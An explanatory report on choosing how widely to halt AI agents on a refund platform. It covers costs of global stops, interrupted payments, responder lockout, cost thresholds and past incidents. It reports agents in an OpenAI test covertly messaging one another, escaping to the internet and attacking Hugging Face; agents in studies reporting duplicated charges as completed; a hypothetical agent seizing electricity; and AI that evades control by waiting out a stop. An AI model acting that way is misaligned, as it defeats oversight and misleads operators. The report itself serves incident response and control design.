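A trading firm that cancels every client's orders because of one faulty algorithm also cancels the orders of clients whose algorithms work properly. A global stop on the refund platform would similarly harm shops whose agents work properly. It could also leave work half-finished, lock responders out of their own tools or cause a second outage. Engineers can prevent some of these harms through better design, but others come with any stop that covers every agent.

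### Healthy customers lose service

Suppose only the shoe shop's agent is paying wrong refunds, and the operator halts all 40 shops for an hour. If each shop's agent handles 30 conversations an hour, the other 39 shops leave 1,170 shoppers without an answer. Some will try again later, and others will ask their bank to reverse a payment, which makes more work for the shop.

The harm from stopping every agent depends on whether people can take over the work. NHIMG's *What breaks when organisations use a kill switch for AI agent governance?* calls an agent "load-bearing" when a business relies on it to keep work moving. For example, a shop that still has returns staff can answer messages by hand for an hour. If agents handle all its returns, the shop can't process any until they are running again.

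The operator can use each shop's refund figures to judge whether a global stop would do unnecessary harm. If the figures look normal at 39 of the 40 shops, a global stop will mostly disrupt shops that are working properly, although a fault in a shared tool may not have reached them yet.

Scoped stops avoid this harm when the operator knows which shops have the fault. Until then, any stop wide enough to contain the fault will probably include some shops that don't have it. When a wider stop is necessary, NHIMG suggests restricting agents to read-only access where possible.

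### Work stops halfway

Suppose the shoe shop also has a sales agent that takes orders by chat, and a customer buys a $120 pair of boots. The sale has five steps, and the effect of a stop depends on which step the agent has just finished.

| Last step finished | What the stop leaves behind | What puts it right |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check for fraud and reserve the boots | Boots on hold, no charge | Release the boots |
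| 2. Send the $120 charge | Perhaps a charge, perhaps none | Find out whether the charge went through |
| 3. Receive confirmation of the charge | A payment but no order | Create the order or refund the $120 |
| 4. Create the order at the warehouse | An order but no confirmation email | Send the email |
| 5. Send the email | A complete sale | Nothing |

A global stop that kills programs mid-step interrupts many sales at once. Suppose the 40 shops have 1,000 sales under way, each lasting 60 seconds, with three seconds between sending the charge and creating the order. About 50 customers will have paid, or may have paid, for goods that won't be sent because no order was created. Staff will need more than eight hours to sort out those sales at ten minutes each. Stopping only the shoe shop, with 25 sales under way, would leave one or two customers in this position.

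A stop just after step 2 causes the most trouble, because the program restarts having sent a charge request but received no reply. If it sends the request again, the customer may pay twice, and if it gives up, the customer may have paid for nothing.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) created the same uncertainty by cutting the connection after a service had acted but before the agent received the reply. The two small AI models in the main study completed 84% of tasks when nothing went wrong. On tasks a model had shown it could do, it recovered from the lost reply in only 47% of trials. Simply retrying duplicated an action in 53% of trials.

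Stronger models are more careful, but they can't always tell whether an action went through. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on tasks such as billing customers. When a reply got lost and the agent could check whether the action had gone through, the strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of cases. That rose to 56% when the original request was still on its way, because the agent looked for the charge, found none and sent another before the first one arrived.

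Li proves that checking alone can't prevent this unless the program knows how long a request may stay in transit. Few services publish that limit. If a charge can arrive up to 90 seconds after the interruption, and the payment company's list of charges runs 120 seconds behind, the program has to wait 210 seconds before it can conclude from an empty list that no charge exists.

An idempotency key avoids the wait by giving each request a unique label, so the receiving service can recognise a repeat and return the original result instead of acting again. When every service in Li's tests accepted these keys, duplicates fell from 28% of cases to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second, so the platform's own software should attach the key and save it before sending the request. The service must also support the keys.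 In the main study by Sah and colleagues, services recognised them in only three of twelve tasks, and duplicates disappeared in those three.

The agent's own report of the damage is unreliable. In 90% of the cases where Li's agents had duplicated something, they reported the task as completed. Staff can find the damage by comparing the payment company's list of charges with the warehouse's list of orders. A charge with no order, or two charges for one order, suggests that the stop interrupted a sale.

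### Undoing the finished half

A compensating action offsets a step that has already taken effect, as a refund offsets a charge. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't book a car. Their software keeps a permanent log of every tool call and pairs tools with their opposites, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". If retries and alternatives fail, it uses the log to reverse each completed step, starting with those that depend on earlier ones.

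The software assumes that a tool with no listed opposite has no side effects, a simplification that Perera and colleagues acknowledge. An email tool has no opposite, so the software would treat a message promising a refund as harmless.

Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* warns that compensating actions can fail, so they need to be safe to repeat. They also may not restore the original state. Cancelling a flight may refund only part of the fare, and restoring an old copy of a database would erase changes that other programs have made since. Sometimes it is better to finish a task than to reverse it. If the customer has paid and the boots are in stock, creating the missing order is better than refunding the $120.

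A global stop can also block these repairs. Refunding the $120 requires a call to the payment company, so a stop that blocks every call also prevents the refund. The platform therefore needs a separate repair program that has its own credential and follows fixed rules instead of using an AI model, so that staff can run it while the agents stay halted.

### Safe stopping points

The platform can avoid some repairs by choosing where runs stop. A safe stopping point is a place in a process where a pause won't leave a payment unexplained or a promise unkept. The boot sale has one just before the charge and another after the confirmation email.

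Microsoft calls the point of no return in such a process the pivot. Once the pivot succeeds, the remaining steps have to finish. If the shop makes the charge its pivot, the fraud and stock checks should come first, because a check that failed after the charge would leave a payment to undo. A stop then ends any run that hasn't reached the charge, and gives runs that have passed it a few seconds to create the order and send the email.

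Temporal, which makes software for running long business processes, offers stops with and without time to clean up. Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* explains that a cancellation sends the process a request, so that its code can undo steps and notify other systems, while a termination closes the process immediately, without cleanup. Temporal's *Cancellation* guide recommends termination only for a process that is stuck. Developers have to write the cleanup code themselves. A long step receives a cancellation only when it sends a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still working, so a step that never sends one runs to the end.

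Letting a run finish in an orderly way can also complete the harm. If a thief has tricked the sales agent into sending boots to a false address, the operator has to cut the run off before the boots ship and accept the repair work that follows.

Some half-finished work has no good repair. Deleting a record of a message doesn't retract the message, and a service may offer no way to find out whether a request went through. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave AI models interrupted tasks to finish. With only the evidence of what had happened, the models reached a provably safe completion in 9 of 58 attempts. With a planning program's advice on each next step, they did so in 30 of the 58, which still left almost half without that proof.

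Few systems seem ready to roll back the actions a stop interrupts. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found that only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed included a way to roll back actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* recommends sorting actions in advance by whether software can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. Requiring authorisation leaves fewer irreversible actions for a stop to interrupt, but it also slows ordinary work.

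### Responders lose their own tools

On October 4, 2021, Facebook accidentally disconnected all of its data centres at once, and the people who had to reconnect them lost their usual means of doing so (Facebook, 2021). The outage did not involve AI agents.

1. During routine maintenance, engineers ran a command to assess the capacity of the network between the company's data centres. The command disconnected all of them. An audit tool should have blocked it but had a bug.
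2. Smaller sites ran the servers that translate Facebook's web names into network addresses. Each server had a rule to withdraw itself from the internet if it couldn't reach the data centres. All of them withdrew, so nobody could find Facebook's servers by name.
3. Engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network, and the backup network was down too. Many of their internal tools also depended on the missing names.
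4. Engineers went to the data centres in person, where strict security slowed their entry and made the equipment hard to change.

The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a conference talk by a Meta employee (Richard, 2022).

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for websites, had similar trouble in two outages in 2025. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed to make repairs. In the first outage, on November 18, customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that had failed.

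On the refund platform, the on-call engineer might use an agent to search the logs. A global stop would halt that agent too, just when the engineer needs to know which refunds went out. It might also halt agents that watch for intruders. The platform's staff can look for these problems in advance by listing the tools they would use in an incident and checking which ones run on agents or share a network or sign-in service with the agents. An engineer who is already signed in may not notice that new sign-ins would fail, so the check should start from a signed-out laptop.

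Giving staff separate access removes much of this harm. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup ways to authorise staff on 18 key services. Its earlier emergency routes had worked for only a few people and a limited set of tools. The refund platform could likewise keep its logs and console separate from the agents, and exempt a few read-only monitoring agents from the global stop.

Each exemption also creates a risk, though. If the fault lies in the model that every agent uses, the monitoring agents may have it too, and a backup route gives an intruder another way in. Facebook concluded that the security measures that slowed its recovery from a major outage were still worth having, because they protect its systems every day and outages on that scale should be rare.

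### The stop has its own fault

Cloudflare's second outage, on December 5, 2025, began with a kill switch and didn't involve AI agents either. Cloudflare was increasing how much of each web request its firewall could examine, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, and customers' traffic didn't depend on it, so staff turned it off (Cloudflare, 2025).

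The tool worked through a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. Staff followed the standard procedure for the kill switch, which they had used several times on other rules but never on an "execute" rule. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but the next piece of code tried to read the rule's results, which did not exist. That code failed, and the servers returned errors instead of web pages.

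| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | Staff apply the kill switch |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts lead Cloudflare to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Staff reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

The change went to every server, but the errors affected only customers who used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and a particular set of firewall rules. Those customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare carried. The bug had been in the code for years.

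The refund platform's global stop could have the same kind of undetected fault. Suppose a shop's checkout page asks a fraud-checking agent for a risk score before it accepts an order. Under a global stop, the page gets an empty answer. If its code always expects a number, the page may crash, and the shop can no longer sell anything. If the code reads an empty answer as zero risk, the shop accepts every fraudulent order.

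As the Cloudflare case shows, a stop that has worked well before can still fail on something new. The platform's staff can list each stop against each kind of agent and each outside program that waits for an agent's answer, and mark the untried combinations, which carry the most risk.

Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes gradually, including control flags like the one behind the December outage, and reverses them automatically if errors rise. An emergency stop can't wait long for such checks. The refund platform could apply the stop first to a test shop with no real customers, then continue ten seconds later if the test shop's pages still work. A faulty email agent sending 20 emails a second would send 200 more during that delay. The test shop would also need a checkout page for the test to catch a crash there.

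### Evidence disappears

An agent's program may keep the conversation, the model's replies and the results of its tool calls in working memory until the run ends. Killing the program erases them. If a customer's message tricked the agent into paying a $60 refund, the payment company still has a record of the refund, but the message may be gone. Investigators then can't tell whether the cause was a bad instruction, a faulty tool or a dishonest customer, and the platform may restart with the cause still in place. A global stop does this to every run at once, including any that investigators could have used to trace how the fault spread.

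NHIMG lists lost context and missing logs among the effects of a kill switch, though it gives no figures. It recommends storing the state of a task separately from the authority to act on it. Temporal's software similarly keeps a history of each process that survives cancellation and termination and records who ordered the stop and why.

Staff can test their logs by picking a refund from last week and trying to work out why the agent paid it, using only stored records. If they can't, stopping the agent would destroy evidence. Saving each message, model reply and tool result outside the agent's program before its next action prevents this. These records contain customers' personal details, so they need protection and a deletion date.

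If the logs are incomplete, an operator can revoke the agent's credential, cut its network connection and freeze the program without ending it, so investigators can copy its memory. This takes longer than killing the program and may be impractical for 1,000 runs. Even with good logs, an abrupt stop can lose whatever the program was about to save.

### Staff hesitate to use it

An engineer who can only halt the whole platform has to weigh a suspected fault against the outage that a halt would certainly cause. If the agents are paying out $600 a minute in wrong refunds, waiting ten minutes for better evidence costs $6,000.

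MuleSoft writes that operators hesitate to use an emergency stop when the signal is ambiguous. That is plausible, but the company sells a narrower stop and offers no data. The best figures come from aviation. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study of unstable approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway without meeting the conditions for a safe landing. Pilots are supposed to break off such a landing and try again, but they do so only about 3% of the time. Breaking off a landing disrupts far less than halting a platform, so a less disruptive stop may not be enough to overcome hesitation.

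Clear reminders may help. After the fatal escalator accident near Boston in February 2026, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the emergency buttons. In July the same escalator trapped another rider, and this time it was stopped within about two minutes. The campaign was inexpensive, though one rescue doesn't prove that it worked.

Long gaps in incident records between the first alarm and the first action suggest that a platform has this problem, especially if staff spent that time asking for permission. A company can reduce hesitation by offering narrower stops, setting conditions in advance and promising not to punish anyone for a reasonable false alarm. MuleSoft also advertises a restore function that returns an agent to its earlier state, so that a mistaken stop lasts only seconds. The function can't bring back a shopper who left during those seconds, and some incidents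 will still require a global stop, despite the harm it does.

### Someone else triggers the stop

A global stop lets an intruder with one stolen account easily cause an outage at all 40 shops. Even an attacker who doesn't want an outage may cause one by tampering with the controls. Perez describes Triton, malware built to reprogram the controllers that bring a Saudi petrochemical plant to a safe state. Investigators discovered it in 2017 only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

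Hiding the stop is a poor defence against misuse. Washington's transit authority avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

An attacker can trigger an automatic stop without stealing an account. If the refund platform had only its $5,000 daily budget and its $1 limit per run, someone posing as a shopper could halt all 40 shops by holding 5,000 long conversations at one shop. Because the platform also limits each shop to $200, the attacker would have to exhaust the budgets of 25 shops to halt the platform.

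Many narrow automatic stops can also trip together on a false alarm, much as Facebook's name servers all withdrew at once. If many stops trip at unrelated shops within the same minute, a measurement they share may be wrong.

If a stop wider than one shop requires a person's order, that person can first check the alarm against an independent source, such as the payment company's count of refunds. Requiring a second person's approval makes a malicious stop even harder, but in a real emergency the agents keep paying refunds until the second person answers.

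## Choosing how wide to stop

At 2 p.m. the refund platform's on-call engineer learns that agents at the shoe shop, a bookshop and a toy shop have been refunding goods that nobody returned. The other 37 shops have reported nothing, and nobody knows the cause. The engineer could stop the refund agents at the three shops, disable the refund tool everywhere, or ask the incident lead to halt the platform.

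### Six questions in order

1. Is harm continuing? If it has ended, there is time to investigate before stopping anything.
2. What is the smallest scope that contains every known case? Stop that scope at once.
3. Does the suspected cause sit in something shared? If so, consider stopping everything that uses it.
4. Is the separation around the scope trustworthy? If not, agents outside it may have the fault too.
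5. Can the harm be undone? If not, a smaller suspicion justifies a wider stop.
6. When will the extent be known? The answer determines how long a wrong choice will go on costing money.

The engineer should apply the narrow stop as soon as question 2 has an answer, because the later questions can take hours.

Harm can continue after the agent that caused it has stopped. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down a country's desalination plants. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, and their capacity takes days to return, so someone has to start restoring the water supply at the same time as stopping the agent. It is also a mistake to stop agents over harm that has already ended. If the last wrong refund went out at 11 a.m. and the refunds since then look normal, a halt at 2 p.m. may only add an outage, unless more wrong refunds are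 scheduled.

For the second question, the engineer could limit the stop to the three listed shops, but another scope may be better. Arthur's *The Kill Switch* (2026), a guide from a company that sells monitoring tools for agents, recommends checking how many sessions are affected and whether they share a tool, a version of the agent's instructions or a group of users. If only those three shops have received the newest instructions, the engineer can stop that version, which also covers a fourth shop due to receive it at 3 p.m. Arthur also advises finding out which other agents call the one in question, since stopping a payments agent also disrupts every workflow that depends on it.

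If the suspected cause is in a shared tool, model, credential or memory, any agent that uses it might have the fault, but some may not. For example, the 40 shops might share an order-reading tool that fails only on orders from one courier, and only three of the shops may use that courier.

Permission records are a poor test of whether a fault has stayed within one task or computer. Zhan and colleagues point out that a faulty output can cross from one task or computer to another without any receiving agent exceeding its own permissions. A fault may therefore have already spread even if the log shows no violations. A better test is whether agents on both sides of the boundary have read or used the same thing, such as a file, a note in memory or a key.

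The fifth question concerns the agents' actions more than the fault. Huang and Zhou classify actions by whether anyone can reverse them and how much damage they would do if wrong. A shop can cancel a mistaken voucher more easily than it can recover a $60 refund, and if an agent deletes the only copy of a customer's photographs, no payment can bring them back.

The sixth question is often the hardest. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, calls determining an incident's magnitude "often one of the most challenging aspects of incident response". It recommends looking for signs of an attack on other potential targets as well as the known ones. A superficial search can let the incident continue elsewhere unnoticed indefinitely. The engineer therefore needs someone to check refunds from some of the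 37 shops that haven't complained.

### A threshold for stopping widely

Operators can decide whether to widen a stop by comparing the harm from stopping the agents outside it with the harm from letting them run. The agents inside it are stopped either way, so they don't affect the comparison.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | The chance that the fault reaches agents outside the narrow scope |
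| h | The hourly loss if it does and they keep running |
| c | The hourly cost of halting them |
| k | The fixed cost of halting and restarting them |
| t | The hours until staff know the extent |

The costs c and k cover harms such as unanswered customers and half-finished sales. Leaving the agents running costs q × h × t on average. Halting them costs c × t + k. The operator should stop widely if the first amount is larger, which means:

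> q > (c + k/t) / h

Suppose halting the other 37 shops costs $8,000 an hour plus a fixed $20,000, and staff expect to know the extent in four hours. Spread over those four hours, the fixed cost adds $5,000 an hour, so the top of the fraction is $13,000. If a fault at those shops would lose $300,000 an hour, the threshold is about 4%, and a mild suspicion justifies a wide stop. If it would lose $15,000 an hour, the threshold is about 87%, and the operator should be nearly certain before ordering one.

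| Hours until staff know the extent | Threshold if h = $300,000 | Threshold if h = $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.5% | 70% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 87% |
| 1 | 9.3% | Never worth it |
| 0.5 | 16% | Never worth it |

Faster investigation raises the level of suspicion needed to justify a global stop, because the stop then provides less protection for the same fixed cost. A platform that can identify the faulty shops within half an hour needs a 16% suspicion, rather than 4%, before it halts everyone. Good records therefore reduce the number of justified global stops and also make narrow stops possible.

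A stop of intermediate width often works better than either extreme. Disabling only the refund tool at the other 37 shops might cost $1,000 an hour, plus $2,000 to reverse. The four-hour thresholds would then be 0.5% and 10%. If the fault can do damage only through the refund tool, the engineer should rarely need to halt the platform.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the wide stop works at once. If it takes 15 minutes to reach every server, the half-hour threshold rises from 16% to about 29%, because the stop prevents only 15 minutes of harm for the same fixed cost. The four-hour threshold hardly changes.

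It also assumes that the stop prevents all of the harm. If a thief uses a copied credential to do half the damage from another computer, the stop prevents only the other half. Every threshold then doubles, and the operator should look for a different control for the thief.

The formula counts the whole fixed cost, k, against stopping widely, so its threshold for doing so is too high. If the fault has spread, the operator will have to halt those agents later anyway and pay k then. Allowing for this adds k/t to the denominator, which lowers the four-hour threshold from 87% to 65% when h is $15,000 but barely changes it when h is $300,000.

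The hourly loss may change over time. A fault that agents pass to one another does more damage in its third hour than in its first, so an estimate based on the first few minutes will be too low. An average can also obscure a small chance of ruin. If the likely loss is $15,000 an hour but there is a one-in-50 chance of $10 million an hour, the average is about $215,000 an hour, and the decision depends mostly on the rare case. An operator that could not survive such a loss should stop sooner than the average alone would justify.

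The formula also counts a lost dollar the same no matter who loses it. On the refund platform, the 37 quiet shops pay most of the cost of a halt, while the three affected shops pay for the wrong refunds. An operator that counts only its own costs might halt too readily because the shops bear the cost of the outage, or too rarely because it fears their complaints. The operator can ask the shops beforehand what an hour without agents would cost them.

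Finally, the comparison assumes that the investigation takes the same time in either case. A halt can shorten the investigation, because staff have no new wrong refunds to deal with. It can also lengthen the investigation, because halted agents produce no new evidence about which shops have the fault.

These estimates are too rough to justify a decision that depends on the difference between 4% and 5%. Staff can still work out the thresholds for likely incidents in advance, so the engineer has only one figure to judge at 2 p.m.

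### When nobody knows the extent

When the blast radius is unknown, the operator only needs to know whether q is above the threshold, not its exact value.

The engineer can use past incidents to make a starting estimate. If the platform has had 50 incidents that at first seemed confined to a few shops, and five proved wider, that estimate is 10%. This is well above the 4% threshold in one example and well below the 87% threshold in the other, so the decision is clear in both even though the extent of the incident is still uncertain. Further investigation would change the decision only if it moved the estimate across the threshold.

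A quick check can change the estimate. Suppose a fault that extends beyond the three shops would show up at about half of the other 37. The engineer checks recent refunds at three of those 37, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong. The estimated probability of a wider fault falls from 10% to about 1%, which is too low to justify a wide stop even when h is $300,000.

The same check is much weaker against a fault that would show up at only one shop in ten. Three clean shops would lower the estimate only to about 7%, and the engineer would need nine to get below the threshold. No number of clean records can rule out a fault that has reached an agent but hasn't yet affected its actions, such as a false note in memory about sales that start tomorrow.

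An engineer may know how far a problem has spread without knowing its cause, or the reverse. If the engineer is sure that only the shoe shop is affected, a narrow stop is enough while staff investigate the cause. In another case, the engineer may know that a bad instruction caused the trouble but not how many shops received it.

### A short pause with an expiry time

If the evidence is too thin for even a rough estimate, the incident lead can halt the platform for a short fixed period while staff investigate how far the fault has spread. The fixed period puts a known limit on the cost of the halt, which is $24,000 for half an hour in the example. If the fault has spread and does $300,000 of damage an hour, half an hour without a halt costs $150,000, and the loss keeps growing while staff remain unsure. The pause also lets staff work without dealing with new damage.

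However, even a short pause is expensive because part of the cost is fixed. Four hours cost $52,000, only a little more than twice as much as half an hour. If staff need four hours to find the extent of the problem, a half-hour pause costs nearly half as much and ends before they have found it. A short pause is worthwhile when a particular check will fit inside it, so the incident lead should name the check before ordering the halt.

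Reducing the fixed cost helps more than shortening the pause. If runs can wait at safe stopping points and continue afterwards, k might fall to $2,000. The threshold for a half-hour pause would then be 4% instead of 16%.

By the expiry time, the incident lead should decide whether to lift the halt, narrow it or renew it with a reason. If the lead doesn't respond by then, the agents stay halted and an alarm goes to someone more senior. The platform can also tell the shops when the next decision is due so they can plan whether to call in staff.

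Security guidance already treats duration as part of the choice. AWS's *Containment* repeats criteria from an older NIST guide, which distinguish between an emergency workaround to be removed in four hours, a temporary workaround to be removed in two weeks, and a permanent solution. NIST's 2025 guidance keeps the idea but says only that an emergency workaround must be removed "within hours".

#### Ignorance is always available as a reason

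Not knowing the full extent of an incident is not enough by itself to justify a global pause, because nobody knows the full extent in the first minutes. Every incident would then justify a global pause, and the platform might halt several times a month over faults at single shops.

The incident lead should therefore have to name a route by which the fault could reach other shops, and a check that would show whether it has. For example, the lead could say that all 40 shops use the suspect order-reading tool, and that staff can compare its output with the couriers' records by 2:30. Saying "We can't rule it out" would not be enough. This rule could fail against a new kind of attack whose route nobody can name. An estimate based on past incidents, like the 10% above, partly covers that risk because it includes incidents that surprised staff.

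#### Pauses get extended

The formula predicts that halts will be extended, because once a halt has begun, the operator has already incurred the fixed cost and only has to weigh another hour of harm against another hour of halting. The threshold for continuing is c/h, which is under 3% in the first example, compared with 16% for starting the half-hour pause. An incident lead who reviews the pause carefully may therefore be right to renew it several times. However, the hourly cost can rise during a halt as shops run out of staff and customers leave, so each renewal needs a new estimate of c.

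The AI companies' pauses in 2026 offer some evidence on how wide to stop. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) were still on hold, while smaller runs and work on customer products continued. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

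For its next pause, in September, OpenAI set conditions for resuming instead of an end date. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". According to TechSpot, the company first had to validate its fixes and complete more adversarial testing, in which people try to make the safeguards fail.

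These cases show that companies can keep part of a pause in place when the rest ends. Neither company is known to have announced an end date and missed it, so the cases aren't evidence that pauses overrun. Pausing training doesn't cut off customers, so it puts less pressure on a company to resume than a halt at 40 shops would.

A stop with an announced end time suits an accident better than an attack, because an intruder or an AI system trying to evade control can wait for the stop to expire. Gruetzemacher compares automatic stops for accidents to stock-market halts, which allow a quick reset. On the refund platform, a deadline for deciding whether to lift the stop works in both cases, as long as one option is to keep the stop in place.

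OpenAI has also adopted a time limit that works in the other direction. Nolan reports that new monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that training pauses automatically if the teams can't resolve the alert in that window. This limits how long the model keeps running while staff are unsure. The refund platform could similarly widen a stop automatically unless someone shows by a deadline that the fault is confined. A 30-minute deadline would be reasonable if a fault that had spread cost $15,000 an hour, but too long if it cost $300,000.

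#### A stop may alert an attacker

An intruder who sees the agents halt knows they have been detected, and may delete evidence or quickly use whatever access they have left. NIST notes that organisations sometimes redirect an attacker to a sandbox to watch what they do, which delays containment. It advises consulting the legal department first and warns that the delay can be dangerous, because the attacker could gain more access or compromise other systems.

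This objection applies to narrow stops too. The intruder learns as much when the operator halts the three affected shops as when it halts all 40, and the other 37 are still running. If the intruder can reach those, stopping shops one at a time is probably the worst choice, because each stop warns the intruder and leaves time to act. The operator should close everything within the intruder's reach at about the same time.

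Gruetzemacher advises escalating in planned steps, and the widest measures in that plan include shutting down power supplies. Halting the agents at 40 shops is far less disruptive, so there is less reason to delay it by stopping one shop at a time.

### Starting wide or starting narrow

Published advice seems to conflict on where to start. Arthur recommends the least disruptive step that works: first adding a rule that blocks the bad action, then restoring the previous instructions, then disabling a tool, and halting fully only if nothing narrower contains the harm. Stackwell, a practitioner's blog, recommends a global stop when the root cause is unknown or the system is acting unpredictably.

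Stackwell's and Arthur's recommendations are more similar than they look. Stackwell's "global stop" pauses new runs across one agent or workflow, and its blog recommends stopping a single customer or workflow when a broad shutdown would cost more. Arthur's full halt takes one agent offline. Neither guide covers halting a platform with many customers. Arthur also sells tools for some of the gentler steps it prefers and states that it doesn't offer a hard kill switch, so it has a commercial interest in recommending those steps. Neither guide gives data on how incidents turned out.

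The cost comparison can help here too. In the example where h is $300,000, q is 10% and staff need four hours to be sure of the extent, suppose a half-hour check might clear the other 37 shops earlier.

| Order | If the check clears the other shops | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Start wide, then narrow | $24,000 | $52,000 |
| Start narrow, then widen | $15,000 on average | $63,000 on average |

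The $15,000 is the average loss across all incidents, given a 10% chance of losing $150,000 in the first half-hour. Starting narrow is cheaper if the check has more than about a 55% chance of clearing the shops; otherwise, starting wide is better. If h is $15,000, the half-hour costs only $750 on average, so the operator should start narrow almost every time.

An unnecessarily wide stop will draw complaints from 37 shops within minutes, and someone will narrow it. But if a stop is too narrow, the wrong refunds at other shops may go unnoticed until those shops check their accounts. A team that starts with a narrow stop therefore has to schedule a search for further cases rather than rely on complaints to prompt one.

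The events before the Hugging Face attack show how starting narrow can fail. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to a test in which agents are using a shared software service to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff advise that stopping the test isn't necessary. |
| July 5 | After the service fails, responders find that it has been compromised. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
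| July 5 and 6 | Staff block the weaknesses they have found and restrict what agents can request. |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents build a new message board and reach the internet. |
| July 19 and 20 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, links it to the attack on Hugging Face and begins containment. |

An internal test serves no customers, so halting it on June 27 would probably have caused little disruption, and even a small suspicion would have justified it. By July 5 the staff had a better-defined problem and dealt with it, but the agents then used a different vulnerability in the same service. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication at the time. Tests therefore resumed before those leaders understood the extent of the problem. A wider stop would also have failed if it had ended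 on July 7 without that understanding.

### Knight Capital, 2012

The procedure can be tried on an older incident that involved ordinary trading software and no AI agents. Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, a fault on one of eight servers led it to lose more than $460 million. The fullest official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

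The servers ran a router, which took customers' orders and sent them to exchanges in smaller pieces.

1. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work.
2. The router still contained old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a marker on each order, that had once switched the old code on.
3. On August 1, orders carrying that flag reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag started the old code.
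4. The old code no longer had a working count of how much of each order was complete, because Knight had moved that function in 2005 without retesting the code. It therefore kept sending orders.

The router made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Staff tried to find the fault, which was on one server, while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they misdiagnosed the problem and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still had the old code, so further orders activated it there too.

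| Question | What the evidence pointed to on August 1 |
|---|---|
| Is harm continuing? | Yes. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened. |
| What is the smallest scope that contains every known case? | The router. Staff couldn't tell which server was at fault. |
| Is the suspected cause shared? | Yes. Staff acted as though the new code was to blame, and seven servers had it. |
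| Is the separation trustworthy? | No. All eight servers received orders with the same flag. |
| Can the harm be undone? | No, at least not without large losses. |
| When will the extent be known? | Nobody could say. |

These answers support halting the router first and diagnosing the fault afterwards. Halting it would also have been much narrower than disconnecting the whole firm, because the router normally handled about 1% of US share trading. The staff didn't need to know which server had the fault, since the halt would have covered all eight.

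The formula gives the same answer by a wide margin. If the harm is the final loss, even a 1% chance of it would have justified spending up to $4.6 million to halt the router for those 45 minutes. The staff learned the size of that loss only later, but they had some earlier signs. The unexplained positions gathered in an account with a $2 million limit. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, and at that average pace the account would have passed its limit in about a second.

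The staff lacked the means to use those signs. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, fell behind when trading was heavy and couldn't block orders. The account mixed positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where a given position came from. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails naming the router and an error with the old code. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

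Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. The SEC found that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' market access.

Knight's losses were so large that almost any estimate would have favoured a halt, so the case doesn't show how well the procedure handles close decisions. But it does expose a weakness in the advice to start with the gentlest step. Arthur lists a return to the previous instructions among the least disruptive measures and calls it often the fastest way back to safe behaviour. Knight's staff did much the same thing when they removed the newest code, and this made the fault worse.

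Restoring an earlier version changes a running system and relies on a diagnosis that may be wrong. If the engineer on the refund platform suspects the newest instructions, the refund tool should be off before anyone restores the old ones. The engineer can then try the old version on a test shop, where a mistaken refund sends no real money.

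## Halting the platform after credentials leak

A thief who has copied the refund agent's key can use it without the agent, so neither a stop at the shoe shop nor a global stop cuts off the thief's access. That access ends when the payment company revokes the key or refuses the shop's refunds.

Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites, held tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts, which contained sales and support records. Google's security researchers found that between August 8 and 18, 2025, thieves bypassed the agent and used those tokens to copy records directly from Salesforce. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations might have lost data. A company that had removed the chat window from its website would have remained exposed for as long as its token worked.

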